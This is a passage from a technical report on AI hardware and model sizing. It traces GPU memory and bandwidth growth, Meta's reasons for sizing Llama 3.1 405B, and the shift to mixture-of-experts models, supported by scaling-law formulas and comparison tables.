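The results are much weaker evidence of whether such a service would have been profitable. At large batch sizes, the cost per token rose in proportion to the number of parameters, so PaLM cost almost nine times as much to run as the 62-billion version. Pope and colleagues measured a carefully tuned system rather than a product with uneven traffic, and Google could design its chips, software and model together. A company renting ordinary GPU servers would have had more difficulty matching these results.

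### From the A100 to Vera Rubin

Memory per GPU grew slowly, and the big change came when Nvidia began linking many more GPUs together with NVLink, its fast interconnect. The table shows the largest group of GPUs that NVLink connects in a standard system of each type, and the time that group would need to read Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits.

| System | Available from | Linked GPUs | Total memory | Total bandwidth | Link speed per GPU | Time to read 405 GB |
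|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 server | 2020 | 8 | 0.64 TB | 16 TB/s | 0.6 TB/s | 25 ms |
| H100 server | 2022 | 8 | 0.64 TB | 27 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 15 ms |
| H200 server | 2024 | 8 | 1.13 TB | 38 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 11 ms |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 2025 | 72 | 13.4 TB | 576 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 0.7 ms |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 2025 | 72 | 20 TB | 576 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 0.7 ms |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 2026 | 72 | 20.7 TB | 1,400 TB/s | 3.0 TB/s | 0.3 ms |

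The link speeds count both directions. The H200 server was the first of these that could hold Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits. AMAX (2024), a server maker, listed the GB200 rack's specifications on its website on 18 March 2024, four months before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, but customers did not get the racks until around the start of 2025. Nvidia now gives lower figures for Vera Rubin than it first announced. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* lists 1,600 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 260 TB/s of total link bandwidth, compared with 1,400 TB/s and 216 TB/s on Nvidia's current page.

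A GB200 rack has about 21 times the memory and bandwidth of an H100 server, mostly because it links nine times as many GPUs. Memory per GPU grew from 80 GB in 2020 to 288 GB in 2026, or about 24% a year. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' statement that high-speed memory typically grows by less than 50% a year.

Ma and Patterson report that the price of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that accelerators use, rose 1.35-fold between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. They also found that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 while bandwidth rose 17-fold, and they expect the gap to widen. From the H100 to the Rubin GPU, however, bandwidth grew 5.7-fold, which is more than the growth in 16-bit arithmetic speed (about fourfold) but less than the growth in 8-bit speed (almost ninefold).

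Nvidia's newest design uses Rubin GPUs to process the prompt and racks of Groq 3 chips to generate the answer. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports that a Groq rack has 256 chips with about 80 TB/s of bandwidth each but only 128 GB of memory in total. Llama 3.1 405B would need four of these racks for its weights alone, so memory capacity can be a limit even when bandwidth is high.

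### Whether dense models grew with the hardware

The largest dense models shrank as hardware improved, which suggests that memory was not holding them back. Memory bandwidth per GPU rose by about two thirds from the A100 to the H100, while the largest dense release went from PaLM's 540 billion parameters in 2022 to Falcon's 180 billion in 2023. At 8 bits per parameter, Falcon's weights would fill little more than a quarter of the memory in an eight-GPU server.

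GB200 racks are a better test of whether memory and bandwidth limited dense models, because they increased both so much. At 8 bits, a dense model of 2 trillion parameters, about the compute-optimal size for Grok 4's training budget, takes up 15% of a rack's memory, and the rack can read all its weights in 3.5 ms. The larger dense models released after the racks arrived were Command A and Mistral Medium 3.5, both smaller than GPT-3. Mistral Medium 3.5, the bigger of the two, fits on two H100s from 2022 at 8 bits. Over the same period, the largest open-weight MoE models grew to 2.8 trillion total parameters.

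This test has some weaknesses. Developers need time to train models for new hardware, although Mistral's model came out more than a year after the first racks. More seriously, many customers run open-weight models on their own servers, so developers such as Cohere and Mistral have good reason to build models that fit on one or two servers, even if the newest rack could hold a larger one. For those developers, memory capacity probably does limit model size. Closed developers with their own racks may also have trained larger dense models without disclosing them.

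The racks also help MoE models more than dense ones. *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that a service can spread an MoE model's experts over dozens of GPUs in a rack without using the slower network between servers. Nvidia's Vera Rubin page gives its performance figures for MoE models such as Kimi K2 Thinking and bases its training claim on a projected MoE model with 10 trillion parameters.

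The hardware can serve even larger models than these if speed and price don't matter. In his 2024 article, Erdil estimated that chips of the time could serve a version of GPT-4 scaled up to about 100 trillion parameters at 10 to 20 tokens per second, for around $3,000 per million output tokens. He doubted that many customers would pay that, since it is close to the cost of hiring a person for the same task.

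With rack-scale memory, arithmetic is again the main constraint on a large dense model. A dense model with 2 trillion parameters needs 4 trillion FLOP per token. According to NVIDIA, a GB200 rack does at most 720 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so it could generate no more than 180,000 tokens per second across all users. Kimi K2 needs about one sixtieth of the arithmetic per token. Memory traffic would keep a rack from generating 60 times as many tokens with Kimi K2, but even a fraction of that gain is a strong reason to use the extra memory for experts.

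## Llama 3.1 405B as a test of the explanations, 2024

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is the best-documented large dense model since PaLM. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the training run, the reasons for a dense design and the experiments that determined the model's size, so the explanations can be checked against a developer's actual decision. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 15 times PaLM's compute, to train a model a quarter smaller than PaLM.

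### How Meta arrived at 405 billion parameters

Meta repeated DeepMind's fixed-budget experiment on its own training text, using compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters. The best number of training tokens grew as C^0.53, where C is the compute budget. Extending that trend to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP gave a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta chose 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens.

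The final run used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest experiment, so a small error in the exponent greatly changes the predicted model size. If tokens grow as C^0.53, parameters grow as C^0.47. Had both exponents been 0.50, with the same best size at 10²² FLOP, the extrapolation would have given about 515 billion parameters. Meta's fit gives 41 tokens per parameter at this scale, about twice the Chinchilla ratio. That is roughly the top of the range that Besiroglu and colleagues considered consistent with DeepMind's data for the largest runs.

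Meta also used its small runs to forecast the finished model's score on a set of school science questions, and the forecast was only slightly too low. This is some evidence that the trends held at scale, but Meta trained no other model with that much compute, so the result doesn't show that 402 billion parameters was the best size.

The exact size probably mattered little for quality. Meta found that the loss curves flatten around their minimum as the compute budget grows, and gave this as its reason for not following the fit exactly. The refitted Chinchilla formula has the same property. For 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it predicts a loss of 1.892 at 405 billion parameters, 1.891 at 563 billion and 1.892 at 1 trillion. The trillion-parameter model would need 2.5 times as much arithmetic per token served, so even a mild concern about serving costs would favour the bottom of the range.

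### What each explanation would have predicted

| Basis for the prediction | Predicted size | Compared with 405 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla rule, N = √(C/120) | 563 billion | 39% larger |
| Meta's own compute-optimal fit | 402 billion | 1% smaller |
| Serving costs, with 36 trillion tokens of use | about 340 billion | 16% smaller |
| Eight H100s, weights at 16 bits | under 320 billion | too small |
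| Eight H100s, weights at 8 bits | under 640 billion | large enough |

The serving-cost row assumes that Meta expected its model to get as much use as OpenAI's models would get in a year at their early-2024 rate. Under the refitted formula, the cheapest way to match the loss of the 405-billion-parameter model would then have been to train a model with about 340 billion parameters on about 20 trillion tokens. The reduction in size is modest because Meta's model already had about twice as many training tokens per parameter as the formula recommends.

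The memory rows give upper limits, and the 8-bit limit would be lower in practice because the server also has to store users' conversations. Memory does not seem to have determined the model's size, since Meta does not give it as a reason in its paper and the model is too big for one server in the 16-bit format Meta trained it in. Meta was also experimenting with image input, which would have added about 100 billion parameters to the model.

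The compute-optimal explanation fits best, partly because Meta used a compute-optimal fit to choose the model's size. On Meta's curve, a dense model of PaLM's size becomes compute-optimal at about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice what Meta used. The need to train on enough text is therefore sufficient to explain why a model with 15 times PaLM's compute was smaller than PaLM, without considering serving costs or memory. The same curve gives about 1.35 trillion parameters for Grok 4's estimated compute, so it can't explain why no one published a larger dense model in 2025.

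The serving-cost argument better explains the other models in the family. Meta expected the 8-billion and 70-billion versions to be cheap and widely used, and it overtrained them because overtrained models outperform compute-optimal models that cost the same to run. It used the 405B model differently, as a teacher to improve the smaller ones during post-training.

The supply of text may also have affected the model's size. All three Llama 3.1 models trained on roughly the same amount of text, and Meta describes its whole corpus as about 15 trillion tokens. With compute and tokens both fixed, C = 6ND gives a size of about 405 billion parameters. Meta does not cite limited text as a reason for the size, but a developer with that corpus could not have trained the 340-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens without repeating text or finding more.

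### Training on 16,000 GPUs

Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. Each copy of the model was spread across 128 GPUs in 16 servers. Each server held some of the layers, and its eight GPUs split each matrix among them. The cluster ran 128 copies at once on different text and combined their updates. Each GPU sustained about 400 trillion FLOP per second, 41% of its peak, so the run needed at least 67 days.

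During one 54-day period, the run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops for maintenance. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected stops, and a single failed GPU could force the whole job to restart. The cluster still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, and the run needed major intervention from engineers only three times.

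The number of these failures depends mainly on how many chips a run uses and for how long, so a smaller model trained with the same compute would have had about as many. They make very large training runs harder but are little reason to prefer a smaller model.

Meta chose a dense model over an MoE model "to maximize training stability". It wanted a development process that it could scale up easily, and it picked simple post-training methods for the same reason. The run was stable, with few sudden jumps in the loss, and Meta never had to intervene to stop the training from diverging. However, Meta published no comparable MoE run, so it is unclear how much the dense design contributed to this stability. Meta's next generation, Llama 4, used MoE models.

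### The 8-bit version

The 16-bit model needs two eight-GPU servers, so Meta also released an 8-bit version that, according to its *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), can run on a single server. Meta acknowledged that a model of this size would still be challenging for the average developer to use.

Meta converted most of the feed-forward weights to 8 bits but left attention, the first layer and the last layer at 16 bits. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, the weights take up about 490 GB, compared with 405 GB if every weight took one byte. That leaves about 150 GB of the server's 640 GB for everything else, including users' conversations.

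Ordinary benchmarks did not reliably show whether converting the model to 8-bit had made it worse. Some early 8-bit versions scored well but occasionally produced corrupted answers, because unusual tokens such as dates led to extreme values that the format handled badly. Meta limited the scaling factors that caused this. It then used a separate grading model to score 100,000 answers from the 8-bit and 16-bit versions, and the two sets of scores had almost the same distribution. The 8-bit version processed prompts up to 50% faster than the 16-bit version on two servers.

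By August 2024, Llama 3.1 405B could run on less than a full server. NVIDIA ran a 4-bit version on two H200 GPUs and reported scores close to those of Meta's 8-bit version on two benchmarks. NVIDIA measured these scores itself, and two GPUs leave little spare memory for serving many users at once.

### Prices and speeds against the 70B model

The 405B model has 5.8 times as many parameters as the 70B model, so it would cost about 5.8 times as much to run if the cost depended only on the amount of arithmetic.

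The gap was often larger. According to *High Gear for Llama 3.1 405B*, SambaNova, which makes its own AI chips, charged $5 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for the 405B model, 8.3 times its prices of $0.60 and $1.20 for the 70B. The 405B generated 129 tokens per second, about a third of the 70B's 411.

SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases efficiency-optimized Llama 3.3 70B large language model* (2024) reports a comparison by Meta in which Llama 3.1 405B costs 10 times as much as Llama 3.3 70B for input ($1 against $0.10) and 4.5 times as much for output ($1.80 against $0.40).

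Specialised hardware could make the 405B very fast, but not cheap. The chip company Cerebras advertised 969 tokens per second at $6 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, at least 10 times what other providers charged for a 70B model.

Commercial services eventually dropped the model. By late 2026, *Llama 3.1 Instruct 405B API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, a page from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI services, listed no remaining providers. The firm's *Llama 3.3 Instruct 70B* page still listed prices for that model, $0.65 for input and $0.71 for output. Llama 3.3 70B is less than five months newer, so the 405B's age can't be the main reason services dropped it. The more likely reason is its running costs, along with competition from newer models that were better and cheaper.

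### Llama 3.3 70B

Meta released Llama 3.3 70B on 6 December 2024, less than five months after the 405B. In a post reproduced in heise online's *Llama 3.3*, Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle claimed that the new model matched the 405B's performance and credited advances in post-training. The scores in Meta's model card, *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct*, are more mixed.

| Test | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
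|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval: following instructions | 87.5 | 92.1 | 88.6 |
| MATH: competition mathematics | 68.0 | 77.0 | 73.8 |
| GPQA Diamond: hard science questions | 48.0 | 50.5 | 49.0 |
| HumanEval: writing code | 80.5 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| MBPP EvalPlus: writing code | 86.0 | 87.6 | 88.6 |
| MGSM: mathematics in several languages | 86.9 | 91.1 | 91.6 |
| MMLU: exam questions | 86.0 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
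| MMLU-Pro: harder exam questions | 66.4 | 68.9 | 73.3 |
| BFCL v2: using software tools | 77.5 | 77.3 | 81.1 |

Llama 3.3 beat the 405B on three of the nine tests and came within about a point on three more. It gained most on mathematics, code and following instructions, which developers can teach effectively in post-training. It did not improve on MMLU, which depends more on knowledge from pre-training, and on MMLU-Pro it closed only 2.5 points of the 6.9-point gap between the earlier 70B and the 405B. The larger model probably kept an advantage in knowledge.

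Llama 3.3 also used newer post-training methods than Llama 3.1 405B. It came only in the 70B size, so it is unclear how much those methods would have improved the 405B. Some of the 70B model's gains may have come from a larger model, since its training data included more than 25 million synthetic examples. Meta did not name the model that wrote them.

Customers, though, could get most of the 405B's quality from the 70B at a fraction of the price. Erdil noted that by mid-December 2024 the two best open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's quality index were Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 70B, both dense and less than a third of the 405B's size. A developer deciding what to train in 2025 would have seen that a very large dense model could lose its lead to a much smaller one within months.

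### How far the case generalises

Meta had no large paid service to supply, so its incentives differed from those of OpenAI or Anthropic. It did have some serving costs, because it offered the 405B free to users in the United States on WhatsApp and its own website. But a company selling access to its models would have had more reason to build a smaller flagship, so Meta's choice of a compute-optimal one is weak evidence about how much serving costs mattered elsewhere.

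The case also shows that building a dense model of this size was practical in 2024. Meta trained one stably, and other companies served it at usable speeds. Others probably did not hold back from following Meta because the engineering was out of reach, at least if they had 16,000 H100s.

It is uncertain whether any developer has since trained a dense model with as much compute. Epoch AI estimates that some later runs used more, with Grok 4 at about 13 times Meta's compute, but xAI has not disclosed whether Grok 4 is dense. Nikolić found that his method gave valid lower bounds on size for both dense and MoE open-weight models, so a closed model with a high estimate could be either kind.

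The later dense models with published sizes probably used less compute than Llama 3.1 405B. To reach its 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in pre-training, Mistral Medium 3.5 would have needed about 49 trillion tokens and Command A about 57 trillion, compared with the 40 trillion that Meta reports for Llama 4 Scout. A developer could reach those totals by repeating text or generating more of it, and heavy reinforcement learning would add compute that the token count leaves out, so these estimates don't rule out either model having used as much compute.

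## The move to mixture-of-experts models, 2021 to 2026

Meta built Llama 3.1 405B as a dense model in 2024, then used a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design for all of Llama 4 less than a year later. Most other developers of large open-weight models made the same move between 2023 and 2026. An MoE design lets developers add parameters with little extra arithmetic per token, which may be why dense models stopped growing. However, Google had trained an MoE model with over a trillion parameters before it released PaLM, a dense model, and researchers disagreed for years about whether the advantage would last at large scale.

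### How a token reaches its experts

The router in each MoE layer is a small matrix. The layer multiplies the token's list of numbers by this matrix to get one score per expert, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With four experts and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the probabilities are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. The layer multiplies the output of each chosen expert by that expert's probability before adding the results.

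The router also learns through this multiplication. Picking an expert is an all-or-nothing choice, which gives training no slope to follow, but the probabilities change smoothly with the router's weights. If an expert's output helped predict the next token, training raises the probability of picking that expert for similar tokens.

Without a correction, routers tend to favour a few experts. The popular ones get more training, improve and attract still more tokens, while the others take up memory for nothing. The imbalance also slows the whole system, because the other chips have to wait for the ones that hold the busy experts. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, used two remedies:

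- **A capacity limit.** Each expert accepts its even share of the batch, times a safety factor. With 1,024 tokens, eight experts and a factor of 1.25, the limit is 160 tokens. If the router sends 200 tokens to one expert, 40 of them skip the layer and pass to the next one unchanged. In their experiments this typically happened to less than 1% of tokens.
- **A balancing penalty.** For each expert, the training procedure multiplies the fraction of tokens it received by its average probability. It adds these products up and multiplies the sum by the number of experts. With perfect balance the result is 1. If one of four experts gets 70% of the tokens and the others get 10% each, with probabilities to match, it is 2.08. The procedure adds 0.01 times this number to the loss, which is enough to even out the load without drowning out the main goal of predicting text.

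### The size and number of experts

A developer who has settled on the number of total and active parameters still has to choose between a few large experts and many small ones. The 100-billion-parameter example from the start of this report has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, which allows 28 pairs. If the developer halves the size of each expert and uses four out of sixteen, the total and active parameters stay the same, but the number of combinations rises to 1,820. GLaM, a sparse model that Google built in 2021, uses two of 64 experts, which allows 2,016 combinations. DeepSeek-V3 uses eight of 256, which allows about 4 × 10¹⁴.

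In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) named this property granularity. It is the width of a standard feed-forward block divided by the width of one expert, so experts half the standard width have a granularity of 2. Small experts add routing work, because the router has to score each one. In one of their timed runs on A100 GPUs, a granularity of 8 gave the best results, and at 16 the extra routing outweighed the gain.

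Many recent models also have shared experts, which process every token. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) attributes the combination of shared experts and small routed experts to DeepSeekMoE, a 2024 design from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Shared experts can learn what nearly all text needs, such as grammar, so the routed experts don't each have to learn it. There is less evidence on how many shared experts to use. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares its formula with five earlier MoE scaling laws, none of which includes the proportion of experts that are shared.

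### Why the early sparse models did not displace dense ones

The modern MoE layer dates from *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), in which Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google trained layers that had up to thousands of experts but used only a handful for each input. Google then built three sparse transformers before PaLM: GShard in June 2020, the largest Switch Transformer in January 2021 and GLaM in December 2021. All three had more total parameters than PaLM.

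GShard and the Switch Transformer did not compete with GPT-3. Each used only about 1.5 billion parameters per token, roughly as many as OpenAI's GPT-2 had in 2019. GShard was a translation model, and the Switch Transformer learned to fill gaps in text before developers adapted it to specific tasks.

The Switch Transformer was efficient, though. Fedus and colleagues compared a version with 128 experts to dense models on the same hardware. It reached their quality threshold in 63 to 73 hours, while a larger dense model took 131 hours and a dense model with the same amount of arithmetic per token never reached it during training. But they thought complexity, communication overhead and unstable training had kept MoE models from spreading, and noted that software libraries and chips were still designed for dense matrices. In one test, training broke down when they stored numbers in a common 16-bit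 format. They fixed this by using 32-bit numbers only inside the router, which was as fast as using the 16-bit format throughout.

GLaM was the first of the three to compete directly with GPT-3. It had 1.2 trillion parameters, of which 96.6 billion were active for each token. *GLaM* (Du, Huang et al., 2021) compares the two models on 29 language tasks. GLaM averaged 62.7 against GPT-3's 56.9 with no examples in the prompt, and 68.1 against 65.2 with several. It needed about half the arithmetic per token. Training GLaM took a third of the energy, even though it used slightly more compute by the 6ND formula because it trained on about 600 billion tokens. The energy saving must therefore have come mostly from newer chips and more efficient data centres.

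GLaM had drawbacks that a dense model of the time did not. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 2.4 TB and would need four A100 servers of 2021, while GPT-3's weights fit on one. Du and colleagues also wrote that training at this scale was so expensive that there was little room to tune it. They skipped updates that contained invalid numbers and restarted from an earlier saved copy whenever the loss jumped.

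PaLM appeared four months after GLaM and used 5.6 times as many parameters per token. Google had probably settled PaLM's design before it had GLaM's full results. One successful sparse model was also weak evidence that the approach would keep working as models grew, and the first systematic study suggested that it might not.

### A predicted limit on sparse models

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, published their study in February 2022, a month before the Chinchilla paper and with several of the same DeepMind researchers. They trained 168 models with three routing methods, six base sizes and up to 512 experts, and fitted this formula to the losses:

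**log L = a log N + b log E + c (log N)(log E) + d**

N is the number of parameters that a token uses and E is the number of experts, which they adjusted because very small and very large numbers of experts help less. Both a and b are negative, so larger models and more experts lower the loss. But c is positive, so each additional expert helps less as N grows. The benefit disappears when b + c log N = 0, at

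**N = 10^(−b/c)**

For the best routing method, b was −0.108 and c was 0.009, which gives a limit of about 1 trillion active parameters (937 billion before rounding). The limits for the other two methods were 85 billion and 83 billion, well below the size of GPT-3.

The limit is very uncertain because it is ten raised to the power of a ratio. If c were 0.0086, the limit would be 3.6 trillion, and if c were 0.0094, it would be about 310 billion. Clark and colleagues recommended routing for any base model up to 1.3 billion parameters, a much narrower range than the extrapolation covers.

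The bigger problem was that every model, whatever its size, trained on the same 130 billion tokens. Clark and colleagues pointed out that the limits they found depended heavily on this number, and they expected the limits to rise with more training. A month later, the Chinchilla paper showed that large models needed more than ten times as much text.

### Training length and expert size

Krajewski and colleagues let the amount of training text vary. They ran more than 100 experiments with models of 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters, trained on 16 to 130 billion tokens, with granularities from 1 to 16. Each MoE layer had 64 times as many parameters as a token used in it. They extended the Chinchilla formula with a term for granularity:

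**L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β**

Here N is the total parameter count, D is the number of training tokens and G is the granularity. With the fitted values (g = 2.1, γ = 0.58, a = 18.1 and α = 0.115), raising granularity from 1 to 32 cuts the part of the loss due to limited model size by 9%. Making the model 2.3 times as large would cut it by the same amount, but raising granularity adds parameters only in the router.

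"Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts" predicted that an MoE model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP would match a dense model trained with 20 times as much. At 10²⁵ FLOP the predicted factor exceeds 40, so the advantage grows with scale. Clark and colleagues had found that it disappears, and the paper attributed the difference to training length. If the number of tokens stays fixed while models grow, both kinds of model end up badly undertrained and the dense one performs better. If each model is trained on the best number of tokens for its compute budget, the MoE model performs better at every size.

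The factor of 40 is much less certain than the direction. Their largest models used only about 90 million parameters per token, so their biggest MoE runs took somewhat under 10²⁰ FLOP, and reaching 10²⁵ means extrapolating by a factor of more than 100,000. They also counted only arithmetic, not the work of moving tokens between chips.

This explanation links the rise of MoE models to the Chinchilla result. Under Kaplan's scaling law, developers trained big models on relatively little text, which is where MoE models have the least advantage. The later move to training on trillions of tokens made big dense models too expensive for their budgets and MoE models more attractive.

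### How much of the model to use for each token

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, asked what fraction of the experts should be idle. These Apple researchers defined sparsity S as the share of experts that a token does not use, so a model that picks two of 64 experts has a sparsity of 97%. They trained models at seven levels from 0 to 98%, with budgets between 3 × 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP, and fitted

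**L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ N^γ) + e**

The first two terms and e are the Chinchilla formula, with N as total parameters. The third term adds a direct effect of sparsity, and the fourth lets that effect vary with model size.

With no limit on total size, raising sparsity at every budget increased the best total parameter count, decreased the best active count and lowered the loss. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) refits this formula to a separate set of runs, using a slightly different definition of sparsity, and reports the same three trends at five budgets.

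For a fixed total number of parameters, the best sparsity depends on how large the model is relative to its training compute budget. A relatively large model benefits from sparsity because the saved computation can go toward training on more text. A small model needs all its parameters, and below about 500 million total parameters, a dense model was best at most of the budgets tested.

Abnar and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how the best sparsity changes when the compute budget grows but the model's total size stays fixed. They find in their main analysis and appendix that it falls, but write in their closing summary that it rises. The main analysis is more likely to be right. As compute grows, a model of fixed size becomes small for its budget, which they say favours activating more of its parameters for each token. A separate study of memory limits found the same pattern.

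### What a memory limit does to the comparison

Developers usually thought of MoE models as saving arithmetic at the price of memory. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, tested this with more than 280 runs of dense and MoE models, up to 5 billion total and 2.7 billion active parameters. Their formula is

**L = a E^δ N^(α + γ ln E) + b E^ω D^(β + ζ ln E) + c**

N is the active parameter count, and they adjusted E, the number of experts, as Clark and colleagues did. For any fixed number of experts, the equation is the Chinchilla formula, but the penalties for too few parameters and too few tokens both change as experts are added. The equation also covers dense models, for which E = 1.

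"Joint MoE Scaling Laws: Mixture of Experts Can Be Memory Efficient" found that an MoE model can beat a dense model with the same total size and training compute. The MoE model uses fewer parameters per token, so it can train on more text with the same compute. In training runs at 1.1 billion total parameters, models with two and four experts reached a lower loss than the dense model and needed 36% and 61% less arithmetic per token to run, respectively. As a rule of thumb, an MoE model with E experts, for E up to eight, beats a compute-optimal dense model of the same total size if it trains on E times as many tokens.

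The result has limits. The table gives the best number of experts for a given training budget and memory limit, where the memory must hold both the model and a cache for 16,000 tokens of conversation. A model with one expert is a dense model.

| Training compute (FLOP) | 24 GB (a gaming GPU) | 80 GB (one H100) | 640 GB (eight H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
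| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

Dense models are the better choice when the training budget is large and memory is small. With eight times as much memory, the training budget at which 16 experts is best rises from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP. If that pattern continued, a dense model would be best for one eight-GPU server at around 10²⁶ FLOP, only a few times what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. For a GB200 rack, which has 21 times the memory of that server, a dense model would be best only above 10²⁸ FLOP, more than any known training run has used. These are long extrapolations from small models, and they probably understate the advantage of MoE because the study used only one expert per token and no small experts. But they suggest that rack-scale memory removed the main technical reason to build a very large dense model.

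### The models that developers built

Du and colleagues give the sizes of the three Google models in the table. The later figures come from developers' papers, model cards and announcements, except for Kimi K3's active count, which comes from the press. A dash marks a missing token count.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
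| GShard | June 2020 | 600 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.3% | – |
| Switch Transformer (largest) | January 2021 | 1.5 trillion | 1.5 billion | 0.1% | – |
| GLaM | December 2021 | 1.2 trillion | 96.6 billion | 8% | 0.6 trillion |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 14.8 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 109 billion | 17 billion | 16% | 40 trillion |
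| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400 billion | 17 billion | 4% | 22 trillion |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | unreleased | about 2 trillion | 288 billion | 14% | – |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3% | 15.5 trillion |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6% | – |
| Trinity Large | January 2026 | 400 billion | 13 billion | 3% | 17 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3% | over 32 trillion |
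| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 4% | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 5% | – |

In the nineteen months from DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3, the largest total parameter count among released models rose about fourfold, and the active parameter count rose nearly threefold. Kimi K3 was the first model since GLaM with about 100 billion active parameters.

Meta moved from dense models to mixture-of-experts models with Llama 4. In Maverick, MoE layers alternate with dense ones, and each MoE layer sends a token to one shared expert and one of 128 routed experts. Maverick has almost as many total parameters as the dense Llama 3.1 405B but uses 4% as many per token. Meta also announced Behemoth, which would serve as a teacher for the smaller models, as the 405B had before. Behemoth has five times the total parameters of the 405B but 29% fewer active ones.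 Meta was still training Behemoth at the time of the announcement and never released it, so nobody outside the company can check how well a model with so many active parameters worked.

All the released models since 2023 use far fewer active parameters than the MoE scaling laws recommend for the lowest training loss. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For that amount of compute, interpolating between the optimal sizes that Krajewski and colleagues list gives about 220 billion active parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used a sixth as many active parameters and six times as many tokens.

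Ludziejewski and colleagues also found that using experts lowers the best number of active parameters only moderately. At 10²² FLOP, the best number falls by 35%, from 18.8 billion for a dense model to 12.2 billion for a model with 32 experts. Sparsity alone therefore does not explain why mixture-of-experts models have so few active parameters. The cost and speed of serving probably explain more of it, as they did for overtrained dense models.

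### DeepSeek-V3 and two dense alternatives

The table compares DeepSeek-V3 with two dense models, one of the same total size and a smaller one that takes the same training compute. It uses the formulas 6ND for training and 2N for serving, and the size of the smaller model comes from N = √(C/120).

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Dense, same total size and text | Dense, same training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
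| Parameters per token | 37 billion | 671 billion | 165 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| FLOP per token served | 74 billion | 1,340 billion | 330 billion |
| Weights at 8 bits | 671 GB | 671 GB | 165 GB |

A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have taken 18 times as much compute to train as DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts (MoE) model of the same size, and would take 18 times as much arithmetic to run. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which comes to 57 days. The same cluster would have needed nearly three years to train the dense model. The true gap is probably a little smaller, because MoE training loses some time to sending tokens between chips. In a busy service, the saving in running costs is also smaller than 18-fold,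 because the GPUs still have to read nearly all the experts from memory.

Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with a dense model of the same total size favors the MoE design in one respect, because the dense model would probably be better. Krajewski and colleagues assumed that a sparse model is unlikely to beat a dense one of the same total size, which uses all its parameters for every token. A fairer comparison is with the 165-billion-parameter dense model, which takes the same compute to train. DeepSeek-V3 needs less than a quarter of that model's arithmetic to serve each token, but four times its memory.

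Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with a real dense model gives a rough check on its quality. Llama 3.1 405B came out five months earlier and took almost twelve times as much training compute. It scored 88.6 on MMLU and 73.3 on the harder MMLU-Pro, while DeepSeek reported 88.5 and 75.9 for its own model. The two models also differ in their data and post-training, so sparsity explains only part of the difference in compute. Still, an MoE model had matched the largest dense model of its generation with a small fraction of the compute, and any developer planning a model in 2025 would have known this.

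### Whether sparsity stopped dense growth

Google introduced GLaM, a large mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, before PaLM, which was dense. Large MoE models were therefore already an option while dense models were still setting size records.

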